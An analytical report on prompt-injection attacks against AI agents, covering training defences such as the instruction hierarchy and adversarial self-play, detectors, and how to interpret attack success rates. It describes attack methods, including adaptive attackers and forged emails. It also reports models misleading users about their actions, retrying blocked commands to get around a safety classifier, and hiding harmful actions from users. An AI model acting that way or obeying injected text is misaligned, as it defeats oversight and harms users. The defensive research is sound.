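Many companies seem to have given agents access without waiting for them to resist injection. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes an independent review, published that June, of 100 agents in production use. The review found that only 11% would survive a single hostile document. Companies were still giving agents access to email, code repositories and internal documents. The chief executive of Ox Security told Infosecurity Magazine in late 2026 that companies connect agents to critical systems while relying on signs of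 trustworthiness from an earlier era. Ox sells security products and gains from alarm, but even if both assessments are much too harsh, companies granted a good deal of access before agents could resist injection.

### OpenAI's dots

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working between conversations. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). A dot can notice an unsent invoice and prepare it for approval without a request from the user. That means it reads new messages while nobody is watching, so it has many more chances to encounter a prompt injection than an agent that waits for a task.

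Less than four weeks earlier, on 3 September, OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers dots. The card reported that the share of indirect injection attacks withstood in OpenAI's internal tests had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%. A large gain in resistance was thus followed by an agent with wider permissions, which is consistent with the prediction.

OpenAI's appendix on dots, added to the card on launch day, gives some support to a causal reading. Because dots would read more incoming email, the company ran extra tests, including the 50,000-email trial and another in which an automated attacker kept revising one email based on the agent's responses. That attacker failed in all 2,638 valid attempts. Human testers, who impersonated colleagues and online marketplaces, did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI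 rewrote the confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios. It acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" but judged the launch appropriate because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. OpenAI's leadership drew on an internal report about the safeguards when making the final decision.

So OpenAI checked resistance before it granted the new permissions, and it gave the difficulty of attack as a reason to go ahead. A terrible result might have delayed or narrowed the launch, but this does not show that Astra's improved resistance caused the launch. Astra was also better than its predecessor in other ways that matter for an unattended agent, including a lower rate of unauthorised transactions and destructive actions. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT agent and Atlas with earlier models, so it had not needed Astra's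 level of resistance to launch an agent.

Competition could also explain the launch. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had drawn millions of downloads earlier that month, and that OpenAI needed rapid growth to pay for data centres and was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI launched dots at its annual developer day, a natural occasion for a new product whatever the test results. The sequence of dates doesn't show whether OpenAI would have launched dots that autumn on a model as easy to hijack as Astra's predecessor.

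The previous day, OpenAI had shelved a more powerful version of Astra, saying the model had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. It did this under the same commercial pressure, so the company can refuse to release a product when a safety test goes badly enough. But the problem with Astra was deception, and OpenAI launched dots with injection vulnerabilities it knew about.

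### A threshold or a sliding scale

The precondition claim sounds like it sets a strict threshold, below which an agent gets no sensitive permissions and above which it gets them all. Access could instead widen a little with each gain in resistance. For example, an agent might be offered to more users, allowed on more websites or required to ask for approval less often. The difference matters to researchers because, if the threshold were strict and far off, they could improve resistance for years without widening anyone's permissions, until the last improvement allowed everything at once.

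The release histories fit a sliding scale much better than a single required level of resistance. Anthropic let 1,000 people use its browser agent when attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time, let every Max subscriber use it when the rate was about 1%, and made acting without approval a standard feature after its defences had improved further. These rates come from different tests, so they show only roughly how access grew as resistance improved.

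Both companies still withhold some permissions, which suggests that neither has found its agents safe enough for everything. Claude asks before it makes a purchase or shares personal data, and the extension is off by default for large organisations, whose administrators can limit it to approved sites, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. A dot uses read-only connections when it does research on its own initiative, and it needs explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data. OpenAI's system is also supposed to pause a dot when it detects malicious instructions, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*.

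The scale is loose, because access has also widened with no published gain in resistance, as in September 2025, and because companies can relax a restriction for other reasons. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for 5 November list a feature called Personal Finance in Claude and new access controls for large organisations. Fifteen months earlier, the company had blocked its browser agent from financial websites. This looks like a move towards more sensitive data with more control, but a personal finance feature is a different permission from operating a bank's website, so the change is weak evidence that better resistance led to wider access.

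Ox Security's head of research told Infosecurity Magazine that "the agent already has the permissions it needs," and he is probably right about many agents that read company email or write code. Better resistance can't do much to unlock access that companies have already granted. The prediction that it will unlock access is more credible for permissions they still withhold, such as purchases without approval and unattended browsing inside large organisations.

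## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Companies make agents harder to hijack by adding detectors and by training the model itself. The training aims at model-level robustness, a tendency to ignore injected instructions regardless of the software around the model. Developers rank the sources of a model's input and train it on cases where those sources conflict. They then train it against attacks that another model writes.

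### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) traced prompt injection to models often giving a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority. It proposed ranking the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and the output of tools, such as web pages, last. OpenAI has since placed its own rules in a separate level above outside developers' instructions, so the order is now system, developer, user, tool.

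A model also needs training to handle lower-ranked instructions that don't conflict with higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues called an instruction "aligned" if it fits the higher-ranked ones and "misaligned" if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should agree to speak Spanish when a customer asks, but not to sell him a car for $1.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" trains a model to follow aligned instructions by splitting a request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", into pieces and placing them in messages with different levels of authority. The model learns to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest level. For misaligned instructions, it learns to answer as if it had never seen them. In the web-browsing examples, an attacker model inserted instructions into search results, and the correct answer stayed the same.

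"The Instruction Hierarchy" simplifies the problem by treating every instruction found on a web page or in a tool's output as misaligned. This makes training easy, but an agent that ignores every instruction in an email can't do much for a user who wants it to handle her email.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, gave the hierarchy a more exact form. Let *B*₀ be every response the model could give, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that the *i*-th source would accept, counting down from the top. Then:

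*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model drops the user's request. But suppose a user asks for a summary of her inbox and a stranger's email asks the agent to forward her tax documents. The agent can do both, so under a literal reading of the formula, it should. The ranking handles attacks that contradict the user but needs an extra rule for attacks that only add a task. The defence in *CoDeL* (2026) has such a rule: if a tool's output asks for an action the user didn't request, the model should treat it as an injection. The gap is in the formula more than in the trained model, which learned to ignore such added tasks in Guo and colleagues' tests.

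Guo and colleagues used short computer programs to determine the model's rewards by checking, for example, whether a response contains a banned word. They avoided using another model as the judge because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Each task has a fixed high-ranking instruction and a blank space below it. An attacker model tests draft messages on the current version of the model being trained, then fills the space with a message that conflicts with the instruction.

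A model could earn most of these rewards by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks where the system message says the password isn't confidential, so refusing counts as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Even with these tasks, the trained model did slightly worse than the original in ordinary chat.

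The hierarchy also depends on software labelling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training increases the influence of text with a privileged label, so a labelling mistake becomes a security vulnerability.

### Adversarial training

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks can learn to recognise those attacks and little else. In adversarial training, developers keep producing new attacks against the model as it improves.

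OpenAI trained the automated attacker it built for Atlas in 2025 with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to a reward. Before committing to an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, and it hopes this extra information will keep its attacker ahead of outside attackers. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that work, giving priority to those the current agent fails to resist.

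Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a larger attacker that learns at the same time as the models it attacks. This is called self-play, and each round goes as follows:

1. The training software picks an ordinary task, a defender model to carry it out, and a place where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data. It tests drafts on the defender and submits one.
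3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't control. GPT-Red then gets no reward.
4. If the attack is valid, the software inserts it and the defender continues with the task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the original task.
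6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

A defender that refused to do anything would deny GPT-Red its reward but receive none itself. OpenAI could check whether the defender completed its task because it had built these exercises from tasks it already used to train agents. When GPT-Red replaces an image, it has to preserve the facts needed to answer the user's question, since otherwise the defender could not complete the task.

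In early runs against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an older OpenAI paper, countered this by rewarding attacks that differed from previous ones. GPT-Red instead faces many defenders with different weaknesses. *CoER* (2026) trains both sides against past opponents as well as current ones, which should make a defender less likely to forget how to resist an old attack.

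OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red, an attacker model it doesn't release, to write injections for training GPT-5.6, and it continued the approach with Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), acknowledges that a model can look safer just by doing less. It reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests, but these results come from OpenAI's own tests.

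Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. It puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply.

This training only partly carries over to new attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left coding agents out of the training. The model resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests, far more than earlier models did, but Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

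GPT-Red may also miss methods that real attackers would use. It can change only one tool response or a few files in each task, and it has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several messages. A real fraudster might spend two weeks building up a believable correspondence. In late 2025 Anthropic wrote that human testers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red has since broken far more scenarios than human testers did in a replica of a public contest, although Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses.

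### Detectors before and after the model

Some attacks still work after training, so developers also add detectors, such as probes, that check incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Anthropic scans all untrusted content entering Claude's input for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. When a probe flags something, the system adjusts how Claude behaves from then on.

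An action classifier checks what the agent is about to do. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a restricted area. It blocks any command it judges unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying much the same command, while Astra never did.

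Using both detectors seems obviously better than using one, but how much better depends on whether they miss the same attacks:

P(both miss) = P(probe misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the probe missed)

If a probe and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the classifier misses half of what the probe misses, 5% get past both. If it misses everything the probe misses, 10% get past and the classifier adds nothing. An attacker who can test drafts will also look for attacks that get past both, so the overlap between the detectors' misses matters more than either detector's average miss rate.

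Detectors are likely to fail together when they run on the same model or read the same persuasive text. Guo and colleagues tested an output monitor that was a second copy of the model it monitored and read the whole conversation, including the attack. It still cut the share of tasks that human testers broke from 11.7% to 7.1%, so it probably caught some attacks that had fooled the model, but they didn't measure how often the same attacks fooled both copies. Some simpler additions, such as repeating the high-ranking instruction after the untrusted text, helped the original model but did little for the trained one or made it worse.

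A classifier that is given only the user's request and the proposed action can't be misled by a story in an email, so it is less likely to fail in the same cases as the probe. But it also has less information about why the agent proposed the action, so it may block legitimate actions or approve harmful ones that look routine.

### A meeting request and its forgery

Suppose a user asks her agent to read her recent email and reply to any meeting requests. A supplier has asked, "Can you confirm Thursday at 3, and tell me which office you'll be in?" The meeting is real, and she wants the agent to answer. Now suppose a stranger sends her the same words under the supplier's name to find out where she will be on Thursday.

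The two emails have identical text, so a rule based only on wording must treat them the same way, and the agent answers both or neither. If it ignores all instructions in emails, as in the 2024 training, it answers neither and fails at the task. If it follows CoDeL's rule and refuses only what the user didn't request, it answers both, because she asked for replies to meeting requests. A better probe wouldn't help if it looked only at the words. The action classifier would probably fail too, since confirming a meeting is what she asked for.

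The differences between the two emails lie outside their text. The stranger may be writing from an unfamiliar address, while the supplier may have months of correspondence with the user and an entry in her calendar. An agent that checked these could reply to the supplier and ask the user about the stranger. But if the stranger has broken into the supplier's account, the address and the correspondence match too, and the agent may have nothing left to check, though a phone call to the supplier might settle who sent the email.

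Developers could train agents to make such checks, but they would need examples where the same words are legitimate in one context and forged in another. CoDeL trains its model on both attacked and clean material, but the clean material contains no injected text, so a model could do well by learning what injections look like, without making these checks.

OpenAI made a broader version of this argument in March 2026. It said that early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and that models often followed them. As models got better at resisting such attacks, attackers turned to social engineering, writing plausible messages that falsely claimed authority. "AI firewalls", which classify incoming text as malicious or normal, don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind, so OpenAI also wants to limit the damage a deceived agent can do.

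The comparison with social engineering fits the forged meeting request, which could fool a human assistant for the same reason. It fits attacks that exploit the role confusion Ye and colleagues found less well. A human assistant who believes a forged letter still knows that she is reading a letter. A model could be as sceptical as the best human assistant and still be prone to role confusion.

### What training can justify

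Training lowers *s* in the formula for expected yearly loss, which is the share of attacks that succeed. But *s* depends on the attacker, and training lowers it less reliably for attackers not used in training. A guarantee would require *s* to be zero for every possible attacker, which no test can establish because each test uses only some attackers. OpenAI accepts that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

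The best possible attacker would therefore succeed at least as often as any one attacker tested. An ordinary criminal may succeed less often than GPT-Red, because GPT-Red can try its drafts on the defender many times and often sees how likely the defender was to produce each word. OpenAI also ran some of the tests without the other safeguards in its products.

A low measured rate of successful injections can justify a permission if the user could tolerate failures at about that rate, as she might with an agent that books restaurant tables. More justification is needed when even one successful injection would be intolerable, as it would be for an agent with unrestricted power to email a hospital's patient records.

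### Whether more capable models resist better

OpenAI forecasts that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person, and there is a sensible argument for this. A more capable agent is more likely to notice that a supposed meeting isn't in the calendar, or that a supplier has no reason to ask for an employee's home address. Crude attacks have already become less effective as models have improved, and Khodayari and colleagues found the highest compliance with injected web text among smaller models. A stronger model can also provide stronger attacks to train against. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI hopes that each generation will help to harden the next.

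OpenAI's newer models resist GPT-Red better than its older ones, but this is weak evidence that greater capability improves resistance, because the newer models also had more adversarial training. OpenAI has used successive versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3, according to the company's announcement.

Guo and colleagues' training raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a small model, from 84% to 94% across 16 tests, while its score on difficult science questions didn't change. Resistance can evidently improve a good deal without any gain in general ability, though greater ability may also help.

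Comparisons between models released together give little support to the idea that more capable models resist injection better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded slightly more often against GPT-5.6 Sol than against the other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, although Sol outscores both on OpenAI's test of professional medical questions. Without safeguards, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 resisted slightly better than the larger Sonnet 4.5, but Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three, did best. These gaps suggest that developers shouldn't assume the most capable model in a range is the safest, though they are too small to show that capability makes models easier to hijack.

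Attackers benefit from better models too. OpenAI says its own automated attacker becomes more capable as the underlying models improve, and criminals' automated attackers should improve in the same way. People will probably also give more capable agents vaguer and more ambitious tasks, which require the agents to act on more of what strangers write. And if the forged request comes from the supplier's real account, a more intelligent agent may have no more evidence of the forgery than a less intelligent one.

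## How to read attack success rates when judging an agent ready

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, giving an automated attacker 200 attempts at each. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Someone deciding whether to give Opus 5 access to a code repository could reach quite different decisions depending on which figure they used.

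### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

A scenario combines one task, one place where the attacker can write, and one harmful goal, such as leaking a key. The attempt-level rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, here 0.56%. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, here 13 of 40. The scenario-level rate can only go up as the attacker gets more attempts, so it means little unless the tester also states how many attempts the attacker had. Some testers therefore report success within *k* attempts, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works, averaged over the scenarios.

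If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 87% chance in 200.

Measured success rates are usually lower than the formula predicts. Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection replays attacks that people devised in a public contest. Single attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts about a 38% chance of success within 15 attempts, but the reported figure was 20.0%. In the Opus 5 coding test, the formula predicts that the attacker would break about 27 of the 40 scenarios, twice as many as it did.

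The formula fails because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks work 31% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 3.1%. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker will almost certainly succeed at least once in the weak scenario and never in the others, so the success rate within 15 attempts is about 10% of scenarios. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it tested Opus 5 on operating a computer through its screen. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, and every success came in the same one of 14 scenarios. That works out at about 7.5% of attempts in the weak scenario and zero in the other 13.

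The gap between the formula and the measured rates grows with the number of attempts, because the attacker runs out of weak scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for that older model as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface without safeguards, where the rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200.

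The formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. It is too pessimistic when some scenarios are easier to attack than others. But an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, which the formula doesn't account for, so it can also be too optimistic. Testers therefore have to measure success within *k* attempts directly, with an attacker who is allowed to learn.

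### What the system cards report

The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, using the figures in Anthropic's July card. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios broken. Both models had "thinking" on, a setting that lets them reason at length before they act.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
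|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The safeguards are probes for coding and computer use and, for the browser, auto mode, which adds a check on the agent's actions. On Gray Swan's benchmark, without safeguards, single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. When attackers had 15 attempts, at least one succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

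Without safeguards, Opus 5 is clearly harder to hijack than Opus 4.8, by a factor of roughly eight to thirteen. The table can't show which surface is safest, because the browser attacker had ten attempts and the others had 200. The attacks also came from different sources: professional testers wrote the browser attacks, while the coding attacks came from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios but against older models. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 might well do better. Anthropic's earlier cards also included a live contest in which outsiders attacked the newest model, but the company was still setting up the Opus 5 contest when it published the card.

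A good result on one surface is also weak evidence of resistance on another. Attacks on Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding, slightly less often than attacks on Opus 5. In the browser, without safeguards, they succeeded 29.7% of the time. A company that had looked only at the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of using Mythos 5 as a browser agent.

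Even the figure for one model on one surface can change between publications. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's May card, browser attacks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking on and never with thinking off. In the July card, the rate is 0.08% in both settings. Both cards give the same rate, 31.5%, for attacks without safeguards and with thinking on, so the difference presumably comes from the safeguards.

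In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 0.21% for Astra, or about eighteenfold. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on, and OpenAI reports that success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, or about threefold. The two measures have different units, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. But we should expect a larger gain on the internal test, because its attacks come from the GPT-Red approach that OpenAI also used to train Astra.

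### Why the companies' figures don't compare

It is not sound to compare Astra's 0.21% attack success rate with the 3.70% for Opus 5 in the browser, or its 8.5% with the 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The first comparison makes Astra look better than Opus 5, and the second makes it look worse.

In their own tests, OpenAI and Anthropic use different attackers on different tasks. OpenAI reports an average over all its automated attacker's queries, without a breakdown by surface, while Anthropic reports each surface separately. A company can halve its published rate by adding easy scenarios, or double it by hiring better attackers, without changing the model. The companies also change their tests. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI published results on known attacks that arrived through connectors, which link a model to outside apps. By September it had dropped that test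 because recent models almost always passed.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards both report Gray Swan results, but from different tests. Anthropic's card uses 1,130 attacks from early 2026, and OpenAI's uses 1,810 from two rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both, at 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the attacks or the set-ups must differ enough to affect the result. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include them.

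Different tests can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared slightly easier to hijack than Terra and Luna, but in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, it was much harder to hijack than either. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

Independent testing on a single benchmark would solve part of this problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record launched in late 2026, runs new models on the same tests and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with 2.3% compromised within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, was compromised 94.3% of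 the time. A gap that wide would probably remain after any reasonable change to the test, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between the leaders might not.

Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself, though it also works with the developers it grades. Its attacks come from public contests, the newest of which has $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A fraudster who expected to steal more than that would have reason to work harder than the contestants.

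### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The easiest test to run uses a fixed list of attacks. AgentDojo, a widely used public test bed, gives an agent everyday tasks with simulated tools, such as a bank account or a Slack workspace. It plants a handwritten injection that never changes, so a filter can get a perfect score by recognising that injection's style.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences against a much stronger attacker, one who knows exactly how the defence works, can inspect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and has plenty of computing power. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against many of the defences, including some with previously reported rates of 0%. A low rate against fixed attacks can therefore be worthless as a guide to the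 worst case. But few criminals can inspect a commercial model's weights, and *AutoDojo* adds that the attacks often needed a person's help, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test.

Ma and colleagues therefore built AutoDojo around a weaker attacker who needs fewer resources, knows neither the defence nor the user's exact request, and sees only how often an injection succeeds. A language model receives a ranked list of earlier injections, analyses why some did better, and writes a new one. AutoDojo tests it on the agent and adds its success rate to the list. After six rounds, it keeps the best new injection.

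AutoDojo's attacks revealed weaknesses in several defences. PIGuard, a filter that detects injections, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% with fixed attacks to 33.4% with AutoDojo's. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions held up much better. A low rate sometimes reflected the model rather than the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, so any filter tested on that model would have looked very effective.

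Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much they left for outside content to decide. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" is fully specified, while "do all the tasks on my to-do list" lets outside content determine the action. With PIGuard installed, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request was fully specified and in 54.2% where it left the action open. These percentages are for GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, and aren't reliable estimates for Opus 5 or Astra, but the pattern across tasks is more likely to carry over. A developer who tests an agent on precise requests but sells it as an assistant for open-ended ones has therefore probably underestimated the attack success rate.

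People can adapt their attacks as well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which harmful action they had to cause. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

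In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message showed no sign of it in about half of those, which gives the 8.5% success rate. This definition makes sense for studying attacks that users don't notice, but it understates the damage, because a user whose agent reports that it has paid a stranger has still lost the money.

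Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, because real attackers know less than the participants did. I don't think they also limit what a skilled attacker could achieve. The rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

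Anthropic's reasonable reply to all such tests is that its own test attackers optimise directly against the scenarios and get many attempts at each. Real attackers typically have neither advantage, because they don't know how the target has set up its agent and repeated attempts make detection more likely. For example, a company that watches its mail closely might well notice fifteen strange messages from the same source.

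This reply is less convincing when the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can subscribe to the same product and rehearse on their own account, where the intended victim won't see the attempts. Rehearsing against a strong model is also useful to an attacker because attacks that beat it can carry over to other models. In the competition, the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 and went into the benchmark worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the benchmark attacks that beat the weak Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

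The reply also doesn't help much against an attacker who doesn't care which victim he gets. Anthropic says in the same card that one injection on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. If someone sends a single email to 100,000 people whose agents each have a 0.2% chance of obeying it, he can expect 200 successes without trying anyone twice. Because the agents share a model, most mass emails would probably fool almost none of them, and an occasional one would fool thousands.

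### What zero successes in 129 scenarios proves

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero, and a simple statistical calculation can put an upper limit on it.

Suppose the attacker can break a share *q* of all scenarios of this kind. The chance that a random sample of 129 contains none of them is (1 − *q*)¹²⁹. This chance is 5% when *q* is about 2.3%, so if no attack in the sample succeeds, *q* is at most about 2.3% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, a shortcut called the rule of three.

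Each of the 129 scenarios counts as one trial here, although the testers made ten attempts in each. Treating all 1,290 attempts as trials would give a bound ten times lower (3 divided by 1,290), but attempts at the same scenario are too alike to be separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic also saw no successes with thinking off, but that run used the same 129 scenarios, so it doesn't double the sample.

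The bound also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will face. Anthropic instead chose scenarios in which the agent was certain to see a strong attack. These are far harder than ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack, but they may still be easier than attacks that a determined attacker later designs to get around auto mode.

A similar zero has already misled people about Anthropic's coding tool. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code in auto mode, with 72 scenarios run ten times each and an attack success rate of 0.00%. By the rule of three, attackers should be able to break no more than about 4% of such scenarios. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this system, and it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small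 sample. The first test's arithmetic was correct, but its 72 scenarios included nothing like his attack.

A very large number of failed attacks can be falsely reassuring for the same reason. If the 2,638 failed attempts in OpenAI's test of dots were independent, they would give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the success rate. But the attacker kept revising one email, so many of the attempts must have been very similar.

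Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attackers against the same small model. One collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods they hadn't seen, using 40 tasks known to be weak spots. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. A claim that an agent withstood thousands of attacks should therefore include a count of the attacks that differ in technique and not only in wording.

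### From a rate to a yearly loss

A success rate becomes useful for a decision when it is used to calculate expected yearly loss, *N* × *a* × *s* × *L*. The table shows this calculation for two agents, one that reads and sends a user's mail and one that shops with a low-limit card. The value of *s* is the single-attempt attack success rate measured for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, without safeguards. All the other inputs are invented.

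| | Mail agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, exposures per year (invented) | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| *a*, share that contain an attack (invented) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| *s*, share of attacks that succeed (measured) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| *L*, average loss from a success (invented) | $5,000 | $300 |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 | $3 |

The mail agent faces ten attacks a year, and one succeeds about every 50 years. At GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate of 3.1%, one would succeed about every three years, and the expected loss would be $1,550 a year. A more resistant model is therefore worth a lot to the mail agent's user but almost nothing to the payment agent's owner, who would lose less than $50 a year even with Sol.

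The weakest input is probably *a*. The large scans of web pages left out private email, so one attack in 2,000 messages is a guess. If the rate were one in 200, the mail agent's expected loss would rise to $1,000. That uncertainty is nearly as large as the difference between Opus 5 and Sol. The value of *s* is also uncertain, because Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models. An ordinary criminal would probably succeed less than 0.2% of the time, and an expert who had rehearsed on Opus 5 would succeed more often.

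A company that offers the agent to a million people should use the same table to estimate the total harm across all users. Each user has a 2% chance of a successful attack in a year, so the company can expect about 20,000 successful attacks and $100 million in losses. A regulator or an insurer might not accept 20,000 thefts of private mail, even though the risk to each user is low and no greater than before.

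### What rate each permission would need

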